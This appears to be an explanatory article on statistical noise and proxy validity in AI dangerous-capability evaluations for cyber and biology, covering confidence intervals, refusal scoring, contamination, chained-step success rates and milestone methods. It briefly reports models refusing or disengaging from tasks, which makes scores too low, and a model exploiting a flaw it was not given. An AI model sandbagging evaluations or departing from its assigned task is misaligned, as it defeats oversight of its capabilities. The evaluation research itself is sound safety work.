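# Measurement noise in AI safety evaluations: margins of error, harmless proxy tasks and comparisons across scaffolds

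## What a dangerous-capability score is and what it decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a bank's computers or growing a dangerous virus. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests during development and before release. Outside firms, non-profit groups and government institutes run some too, though much of the work stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The result is usually a score, most often the percentage of tasks the model completed. Developers use the scores, along with other evidence, to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs.

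*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. Many impressive skills do not meet this definition. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not supply the centrifuges an actor would still need.

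### From a named harm to a percentage

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. The company starts with threat modelling, working out who could plausibly cause severe harm with a model and how, to identify which capabilities matter. It then assembles tasks that it believes represent those capabilities, decides at what level of capability misuse could occur, and ties that level to a measurable score. According to the paper, a developer would typically use the result to argue that the model lacks the capability and so needs no safeguards. If so, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

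A hypothetical developer goes through these steps for cyberattacks. It fears that people with modest skills could use its next model to break into company networks, so its staff write 100 tasks. Each task gives the model a practice computer with a security flaw and asks for a flag, a secret string that the model can only get by breaking in. These are proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity, and they are benign because breaking into a practice machine hurts nobody. Each task covers one step of an attack, whereas an end-to-end task would cover the whole attack, from choosing a victim to getting away with the data.

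On its own, a language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold (often called a harness), the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Here the scaffold passes the model's commands to the practice machine, returns the output and lets the model try something else. It also enforces a budget, which limits the tokens (fragments of words that a model reads and writes), time, attempts and money the model may use on a task. The same model may score differently with another scaffold or a bigger budget, so part of the developer's job is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance.

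A grader then marks each attempt. In the invented test, this is a short program that checks the flag. Grading real tests involves more choices, as two of the cyber benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model). ExploitGym sets 869 challenges in which the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model gets credit only if it retrieves the flag by running code on the target and a second AI system confirms that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for intermediate steps and pools what the model achieves over five attempts. A model that nearly succeeded at every task would get 0% under ExploitGym's scheme and a respectable mark under ExploitBench's. Researchers write pass@1 for the chance of solving a task in one attempt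 and pass@k for the chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k is never lower than pass@1 and can be much higher.

The developer counts each solved task as 1 and each failed task as 0, then compares the average with a threshold, the level of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. The invented developer has set its threshold at 60%.

### Model A, Model B and the 60% line

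Models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A solves 62 and B solves 55. Is A above the threshold? Is A better than B? What could we infer about harm from either answer?

To answer the threshold question, the developer needs to know how well A does on break-ins of this kind, not just on these 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks might have been slightly easier or harder for A. A model may also take a different route on a second run and fail a task it had passed before. Variation in scores that does not come from a difference in the model's ability is called noise.

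The standard error measures the noise as the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited tasks and runs would give. For scores like these, on 100 tasks run once each, it is about 5 percentage points. (Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so A leads B by 7 points.) The standard error is used to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. About one such range in twenty misses the true value, and the developer cannot tell from the range itself whether it is one of them.

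A's interval runs from roughly 52% to 72% and B's from roughly 45% to 65%, so the threshold is well inside both. The uncertainty is easier to overlook for B, because 55% looks comfortably low and few people are inclined to rerun a test after a good result.

Both models attempted the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence that A is better than B depends on which tasks each one solved. If A solved everything that B did and seven more, the lead is fairly convincing. If A solved 30 tasks that B failed, and B solved 23 that A failed, the lead could easily be luck. Comparing the two intervals by eye is a poor guide because it ignores this difference.

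*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a case much like A's, in which a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a standardised cybersecurity test. That score supports a prediction about other questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from the set, so the score helps predict harm only if the test's tasks are a good proxy for them, which extra runs cannot establish.

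CSIS lists what a developer would need to know besides the score:

- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the skills and resources that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human interventions and physical obstacles that remain
- whether defenders gain from the same capability

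The 62% score measures none of this. Much of it concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, but A's test involved no people.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Noise shrinks as the developer adds tasks and runs. Systematic error does not, because it pushes the score the same way every time.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could serve harmful or legitimate ends, and Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those questions as correct, the score rose to 90%.

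Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused or sidestepped 16, and got 6 wrong. It needed 10 more correct answers to reach the threshold. Since it got about 86% of the other 44 questions right, it would likely have got at least 10 of the 16 right had it tried, unless those questions were also much harder. Repeating the test a hundred times would have produced a very precise estimate of roughly 63%, but the refusals would still have kept the score below the threshold.

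Contamination, by contrast, can inflate a score. A test is contaminated when the model has already seen the answers, usually in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and got in through that one. OpenAI then built a new set of vulnerabilities that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new set contains 20 vulnerabilities. Using fewer tasks to reduce contamination is a sensible trade, but it makes the score noisier.

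Weak elicitation makes scores too low. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that every such test gives only a lower bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. If they are right, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability (rule it in) than to show that it lacks it (rule it out), because one success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. They accept that the standard is lower for misuse, where testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, but they doubt that current testing meets even that standard.

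### What hangs on a threshold

The large developers set out their thresholds in published safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words rather than as percentages like the invented developer's 60%. For instance, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

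To connect a sentence like that with test scores, OpenAI chooses what it calls indicative thresholds. It believes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottleneck steps for a novice, that is, one of the steps that most limit whether the whole project succeeds. It ran four tests of that skill on Astra:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score as marked | Score with refusals counted as correct |
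|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reported that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and treated the model as High as a precaution. On the scores as marked, it was above the threshold on two. The thresholds are also uncertain. Three are set at the 80th percentile of a group of experts who took the same test, and for TroubleshootingBench that group had 12 members, so the threshold depends on how two or three people happened to do. OpenAI also considered red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help out of the model), outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, rather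 than applying a formula to the scores, and it left open that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

The more consequential decision about Astra concerned cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below this level because, in testing, it found flaws and pieces of attacks but could not carry out an end-to-end attack on a hardened target by itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early results and expert assessments left it unable to rule out Critical for Astra. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra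 did reach that level.

As well as benchmark scores, OpenAI's case included tests in which its own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised the model for safety and gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but against a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That finding is hard to reconcile with a definition based on hardened targets. OpenAI likely gave more weight to its own demonstrations, which is reasonable if one success is enough to show that a capability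 exists. Still, generalising from one browser and one kernel to "many" critical systems takes judgement.

In August the decision led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and to delay parts of the model's development and release. When it released Astra in September, it also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can halt the model mid-task. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems. So a mistaken Critical designation also does harm, even if less than missing a model that really is Critical. In November OpenAI gave the same designation to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

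That September, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell below a threshold. Its framework separates CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed an earlier CB-2 decision, explains CB-2 as letting a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise that such a weapon requires. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards that it had applied to two earlier models.

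Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with it but objected that nobody outside the company could tell how high a result would have to be to trigger the threshold. The definition can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated CB-2 threshold among the changes since the previous report. A fixed number would answer the objection, but the developer would then have to decide what to do about a model like A, which scores two points above the threshold on a test with a standard error of about five.

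## Choosing harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Model A scored 62% on practice machines, but its developer is worried about real company networks. The developer cannot test the model on a stranger's network, because breaking in is a crime in most countries and could hurt anyone who depends on the services that run there. In biology the test itself is a bigger danger, because a successful attempt to grow a deadly virus would create a real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends proxy tasks for these ethical and security reasons, but warns that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task.

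Time and expense are another obstacle. If a model completes a whole attack once in 400 attempts, testers need 400 full runs on average to see one success, and each run may take hours. Testers can build harmless versions of a whole project, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, or laboratory trials in which novices work with safe organisms, but these are slow and expensive, so many scores come from shorter tasks. Testers then have to explain why a result on a short task is evidence about the harm.

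### From a threat to a practice task

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives that explanation for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. This template is for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model could not cause unacceptable cyber harm even without safeguards.

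The developer starts with a risk model, made up of an actor, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next most skilled attacker. Since there are many possible risk models, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least those that need the least sophisticated skills. If the AI cannot help with those, they reason, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This inference is reasonable for people but less reliable for language models, which sometimes fail at things beginners find easy and succeed at things experts find hard.

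Next, the developer turns the capability into tasks. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so the template includes a set of practice challenges for each. One challenge might be to find the file that contains a flaw, and another to find the lines responsible. Like the invented developer's tasks, these end in a flag that a program can check.

Developers should base the threshold on human performance. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks using only internet search, and the developer uses their scores to decide what level of performance would practically help an attacker. If apprentices scored 40% on the hypothetical developer's tasks, its 60% threshold would be far too high, and both Model A and Model B would be a concern. Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, so expert estimates can supplement these experiments.

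The developer then decides whether to have the AI work alone, have it work with some human oversight, or give it to people and see how much better they do with it. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests even when the threat is a person, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

Each step also needs a claim that it is adequate and a list of "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false. Two defeaters apply to the choice of proxy tasks. The first is that a developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on, which outside review could help prevent. The second, which is harder to fix, is that skills interact, so scores on separate sets of tasks may not show what the model could do in a real attack.

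Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template does not test for new kinds of attack and relies on the developer to watch for them after release and respond in time. They also acknowledge that it treats each claim as either true or false. They suggest attaching probabilities, which would make some safety cases look much weaker. For example, if a case needs six independent claims to hold and each is 95% likely, the chance that all six hold is 74%.

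### What a pass or a failure proves

When a model fails a proxy task, the result rules out danger only if every route to the harm requires the skill the task measures. Passing establishes danger only if an attacker who gets this help can manage everything else.

Suppose that Model A's 100 tasks all involve exploiting flaws in software. Criminals also get into networks by tricking employees into giving up their passwords. A score of zero would therefore not rule out harm, because the model might still write good deceptive emails. Even a model that solved every task might be little use to an attacker who would be caught an hour after getting in.

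Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, focus on whether the tested skill is necessary for the harm, since developers mostly use these tests to argue that a model is safe. They point out that a single unanticipated route to the harm is enough to undermine that argument. For misuse by people, they think a developer could justify assuming the skill is necessary if its testers understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify this assumption for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find a route that no human would take and that does not need the skill.

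The difficulty of the proxy task also matters. If a practice machine is harder to break into than a typical badly maintained network, a model can fail the task and still be dangerous. If the machine is easier to break into, passing is weaker evidence of danger. Developers should therefore use tasks no harder than the real step to show that a model is not dangerous, and tasks no easier than the real step to show that it is, which makes it difficult to use one set of tasks for both purposes.

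A model can also fail a task it has the skill to solve. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations of agents. The paper also cites researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who found that they had underestimated models on a cyber test because the models sometimes refused the task or stopped engaging with it. Model A failed 38 tasks. If half of those failures came from badly formatted commands, the developer would not know whether A could solve those 19 tasks, and A's score without the errors could have been anywhere from 62% to 81%. Someone would have to read the records of the failed runs to learn why they failed.

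Besides valid proxies, Barnett and Thiergart argue, a developer has to assume that it has considered every relevant threat and that its testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Developers also use tests on current models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursor skills, which should appear before the dangerous skill does. This adds seven assumptions:

- The developer has thought of the threats that the next model could pose.
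- The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor skills.
- The dangerous skill cannot appear without the precursors.
- Testers draw out the precursor skills fully.
- The gap between the precursors and the dangerous skill is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as more computing power.
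- Its forecasts from all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justification inadequate. Publishing and justifying the assumptions would take developers little effort and make their claims much easier to check. The requirement to halt is far more drastic than it sounds, because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well. By their own account, it would stop a good deal of AI development if regulators applied it today.

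### The arithmetic of a chain

An attack usually has several steps, and a model's average score across them can be a very poor guide to whether the whole attack would work. For example, an attacker using the model might succeed at the five necessary steps of a project with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, but if the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the five numbers, about 2.5%, with the third step as the bottleneck.

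| Change | Average of the five steps | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.5% |
| First step rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| Third step rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 66% | 10.1% |

The first step already succeeds nine times in ten, so perfecting it would raise the overall success rate by only about a ninth, while perfecting the third step would raise it tenfold, to 25%.

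Suppose the hypothetical developer's 100 tasks consist of 20 for each of five steps. Model A could score 62 by solving 20, 16, 2, 14 and 10 of them, which gives a 2.8% chance of completing all five steps. It could also score 62 by solving 12 or 13 at every step, which gives about 9%. Model B could score 55 by solving 11 at every step, which gives 5%. So B could be more dangerous than the first version of A despite scoring seven points lower. The developer should report scores for each step and put more of its tasks on the step where the model is weakest, because with only 20 tasks there, solving three instead of two raises the estimate for the whole chain by half.

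To do this, the developer has to know which step is the bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to acting on the attacker's final goal. To find the stages that took the most time, effort and expertise, they used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in historical cases. They then picked 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills needed at the most demanding stages.

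Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 11 of the 50, but this overall rate of 22% is a poor guide to its performance on any one type of skill. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that existing tests put too much weight on exploiting flaws and too little on gathering information and avoiding detection, two areas where the researchers thought AI had significant potential.

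They argue that the main danger is that attacks will take less time and expertise, so they propose measuring how much of each a model saves as well as how often it succeeds. The chain calculation doesn't capture these savings. If a skilled group already succeeds at some step 90% of the time but needs three months, a model that does the same work in a day leaves the product unchanged, even though the group can now attack many more targets.

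### Retries, shared causes and moving bottlenecks

The product gives the chance of success in a single pass, but attackers can try again. How much this helps depends on how much progress they lose when a step fails. If an attacker makes ten passes through the five-step chain and must start over after every failure, the chance that at least one pass succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.025)^10, or about 23%. If the attacker instead keeps their progress and can try each step up to ten times, the third step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The other steps almost always succeed, so the overall chance is also about 65%. In both cases, the attacker makes at most 50 attempts at individual steps.

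Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. If each of k steps succeeds with the same small probability p, an attacker with B attempts has a chance of completing them all of roughly Bp^k when every failure erases all progress, and roughly (Bp)^k/k! when failures erase nothing. With four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the attacker's chance if failures erase all progress, but multiplies it by 16 if they erase nothing.

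They apply this to a published test in which two early Gemini models tried a four-part task. Testers ran each model ten times from the start of each part, and it failed all forty times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts such a model could make before the tester could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. A clean record therefore means little until the developer has said how many attempts it expects attackers to make and how much progress they lose when they fail. The calculation also assumes that the model does no better from situations it reaches by itself than from those the testers set up, which the test does not check.

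Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. A company that neglects its updates probably neglects its passwords and monitoring too, so an attack that gets through one step there is more likely to get through the next. In the most extreme case, the model passes the other four steps on every network where it passes the third. The whole attack then succeeds 10% of the time, four times as often as the product suggests. It cannot succeed more often than that in a single pass, however the steps are related, because it has to get through the third step. Necessary steps are therefore useful for ruling out harm. If a developer can show that a step is necessary and that the model almost always fails it, the developer does not need to know how the model does on the others.

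Shared causes also change the value of retries. The 65% figure assumes that each try at the third step succeeds or fails independently. If the model can instead always pass that step on one network in ten and never on the rest, ten tries at the same network are no better than one, and the attacker would do better to try ten different networks. A tester has to run the same tasks more than once to tell these cases apart.

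The bottleneck can also move to another step. In the five-step example, the fifth step becomes the weakest once the third rises above 0.5. A developer that keeps using the same proxy for each new model may end up measuring a skill that no longer limits attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt when AI changes the cost of each stage. Attackers might also pay someone else to do the hard part. In their follow-up to *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model with some of the component skills might learn the missing ones during the task from the information available to it.

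### Credit for partial progress

Testers sometimes give a model credit for how far it gets through a long task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a version in which testers divide the task into milestones, start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and combine the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task.

This makes rare successes much easier to measure. Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each one time in 20, so it completes the whole task one time in 400, or 0.25% of the time. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance that the tester sees no successes and learns very little. In 100 runs of each milestone, the tester would expect about five successes at each. Multiplying the two measured rates then gives an estimate for the whole task with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with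 0.5 for the full runs. Both methods use a similar amount of computing, since each milestone is only part of the task.

Milestone estimates tend to be too low. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared them with the results of full runs on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as a success only if the model reached every milestone in the right order, the true success rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. They then counted any run that ended with the correct final answer, which is closer to what matters in practice. By this measure, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

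The milestone method fails because models find other routes to a solution. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, 2024), a blog post that came before the paper, describes a maths problem where the testers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. Using a milestone means assuming that a particular step is necessary, and when that assumption is false, the method leaves out some ways to succeed.

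Ten tasks and two old models are not enough to tell how large the error would be in a modern cyber test, but it would probably not be smaller. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, which favours the method, and a more capable model is likely to find more routes that the testers missed. Missing those routes leads testers to underestimate the model, which is the worse error for a developer trying to rule out danger. Milestones still show where a model gets stuck, and they work well for the few tasks with only one sensible route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which requires downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. A developer that uses milestones to argue that a model is safe should also do as many full runs as it can and grade only the outcome.

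When a model makes no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs from an expert. At each step the model produces several possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to choose them, and the expert picks the first one that looks useful. Their formula then assigns the step a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), where i is the chosen action's rank. Even if the expert takes the model's first choice, the step counts as only 50% likely, so a model that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the true success rates, which makes them an unsound basis for a safety decision.

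Simple averaging, by contrast, overstates the chance that the whole project succeeds. In the five-step example, a grader who gave one point for each step passed from a prepared start would report 60% for a project that succeeds 2.5% of the time.

### When models start passing

As models improve, proxy tests can end up counting only as evidence of safety. Developers treat a failure as evidence that the model is safe, but when a model passes, people can reasonably object that the real task is harder, so the developer writes a harder test and the process repeats. Eventually a model may pass every available test while people still disagree about whether it is dangerous. GPT-6 Astra's biology results come close to this, but OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, so a developer can act on a pass without waiting for proof that the skill is sufficient.

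One answer is to begin with the test that would change people's minds and work backwards. For biology, that might be a trial in which novices, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, try to make a harmless virus from start to finish. Developers and their critics would agree beforehand which results should trigger which safeguards. Such a trial would be expensive, and the developer might have a newer model by the time it ended. The result could also be awkward, because if both groups did well, the danger would be real but the AI would not be adding much to it.

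Another possibility is to have several levels of test, with more burdensome safeguards tied to the harder levels. A pass on a fairly easy test might lead to closer monitoring, while only a pass on a realistic end-to-end task would delay a release. This seems more practical than waiting for one decisive experiment, although somebody would still have to decide which safeguards go with which level.

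Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check the proxies. They would describe every task with a set of ratings and test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on others with similar ratings. Their example uses 18 ratings, covering the kind of thinking involved, the fields of knowledge, the resources needed and the nature of the risk. A formula combines the ratings of a proxy and its target into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to work out how similar two tasks must be before one is a valid proxy for the other.

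As an example, the paper compares designing a procedure for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The similarity score is 0.78, which the paper's formula turns into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The paper makes clear that these numbers are placeholders, so they shouldn't be relied on. With the chosen constants, the formula would give even a proxy with a similarity score of zero a 68% chance of being valid. The bar for validity is also low, at a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which would explain about 6% of the variation. Elsewhere, the paper suggests a stricter standard, under which the proxy would have to explain more than 25%.

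Real data could replace the placeholders, but researchers can only collect it for pairs in which both tasks are safe to run, and the most important comparison is between a safe task and a dangerous one. In the protein example, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 ratings for thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on each of the four ratings for risk. If the differences in risk affect how people use the model, data from harmless pairs would not show it. For instance, someone planning real harm might work in secret and be unable to ask colleagues for help.

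## Checking the stand-in tasks against laboratory trials

In biology, researchers can check proxy tasks against what people achieve in a "wet" laboratory, where they handle living cells and chemicals. This laboratory work is also harmless, but it calls for many of the skills needed to make a dangerous virus. Developers mostly rely on cheaper evidence: written questions, tasks that a model does on a computer, and studies of novices who use a model at a desk. All of these are less like making a dangerous virus than a wet-laboratory trial is. Results from tasks closer to laboratory work should count for more if everything else is equal, but everything else rarely is, because laboratory trials produce very few successes to count.

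### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it. It appears to be the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

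The marking exaggerates the models' lead over experts. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. If a question has five statements and each is judged independently, someone who is right about 74% of statements would get 22% of questions right, and someone who is right about 90% would get 59%. A 16-point gap in accuracy on statements would therefore become a 37-point gap in scores.

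Experts also wrote the questions, so each one contains the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that narrows part of this gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what scientists see daily. The new tasks use raw data, but somebody else has already done the experiment and collected that data.

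### Designing experiments on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do some of the work themselves. Its three tasks are designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join, disguising such pieces from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a liquid-handling robot. Each is a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. Eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task without AI, with a limit of five hours. They had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming.

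The biologists averaged 33% on designing DNA, 22% on disguising it and 20% on programming the robot. Every model that attempted a task beat the biologists' average on it. However, Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, and on the disguise task three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90% of them.

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. On the robot task, the nine biologists' average of 20% has a standard error of 9 points, and the weakest model's 51% has a standard error of 14. The difference of 31 points has a standard error of about 17, so it could just about be due to chance. Two other models scored 100% and clearly did better than the biologists. The format also favoured the models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist designing DNA would normally use specialised software or work by hand rather than write a program, and some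 of the biologists' errors were programming mistakes.

Liu and colleagues then tested the robot task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions, using photographs of the equipment. A human assistant ran the instructions and passed any software error messages back to the model. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. Three successes in three attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the true success rate, so the experiments show that the model can do the task but give only a very rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

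The model did better in the laboratory than models had done in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the assistant kept running the instructions until no errors remained, whereas models in the simulation did not always check their own work. If so, the simulation underestimated what a model could do with a patient assistant. The laboratory trial was also an easy case, since it used a commercial kit with ready-made DNA. The model, o4-mini-high, is not among the eight in the main results, so they include no benchmark score to compare with its laboratory result.

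Doing individual steps is also different from planning a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) covers cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy the result. Models managed many of the individual steps, but the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. Some of those failures came from incomplete documentation rather than bad biology, so the score may be slightly too low.

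Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts. The model would be far more useful than its 27% score suggests to someone who could recognise a successful attempt. But the failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only a reader who already knew what the experiment needed could see the mistakes. The model could therefore help an experienced biologist much more than a novice, and a score for the model alone doesn't measure that difference.

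### Novices with a model at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading large language models (LLMs) from 2025 with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks. Most of them did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

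Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is strong evidence of uplift on such tasks, but the size is hard to interpret. The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, which is odd if 4.16 is an average ratio of scores. The figure may instead be an odds ratio, in which case a novice who would score 20% alone would score about 51% with a model, or two and a half times as much.

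Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken using only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But models alone often scored higher than novices using models. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could. If so, uplift could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

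The 4.16 figure also depends on few people, since six of the eight tests used the same ten participants. Another ten might have learned faster or been more sceptical of what the models told them. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried. On the other hand, in one of the long tasks the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

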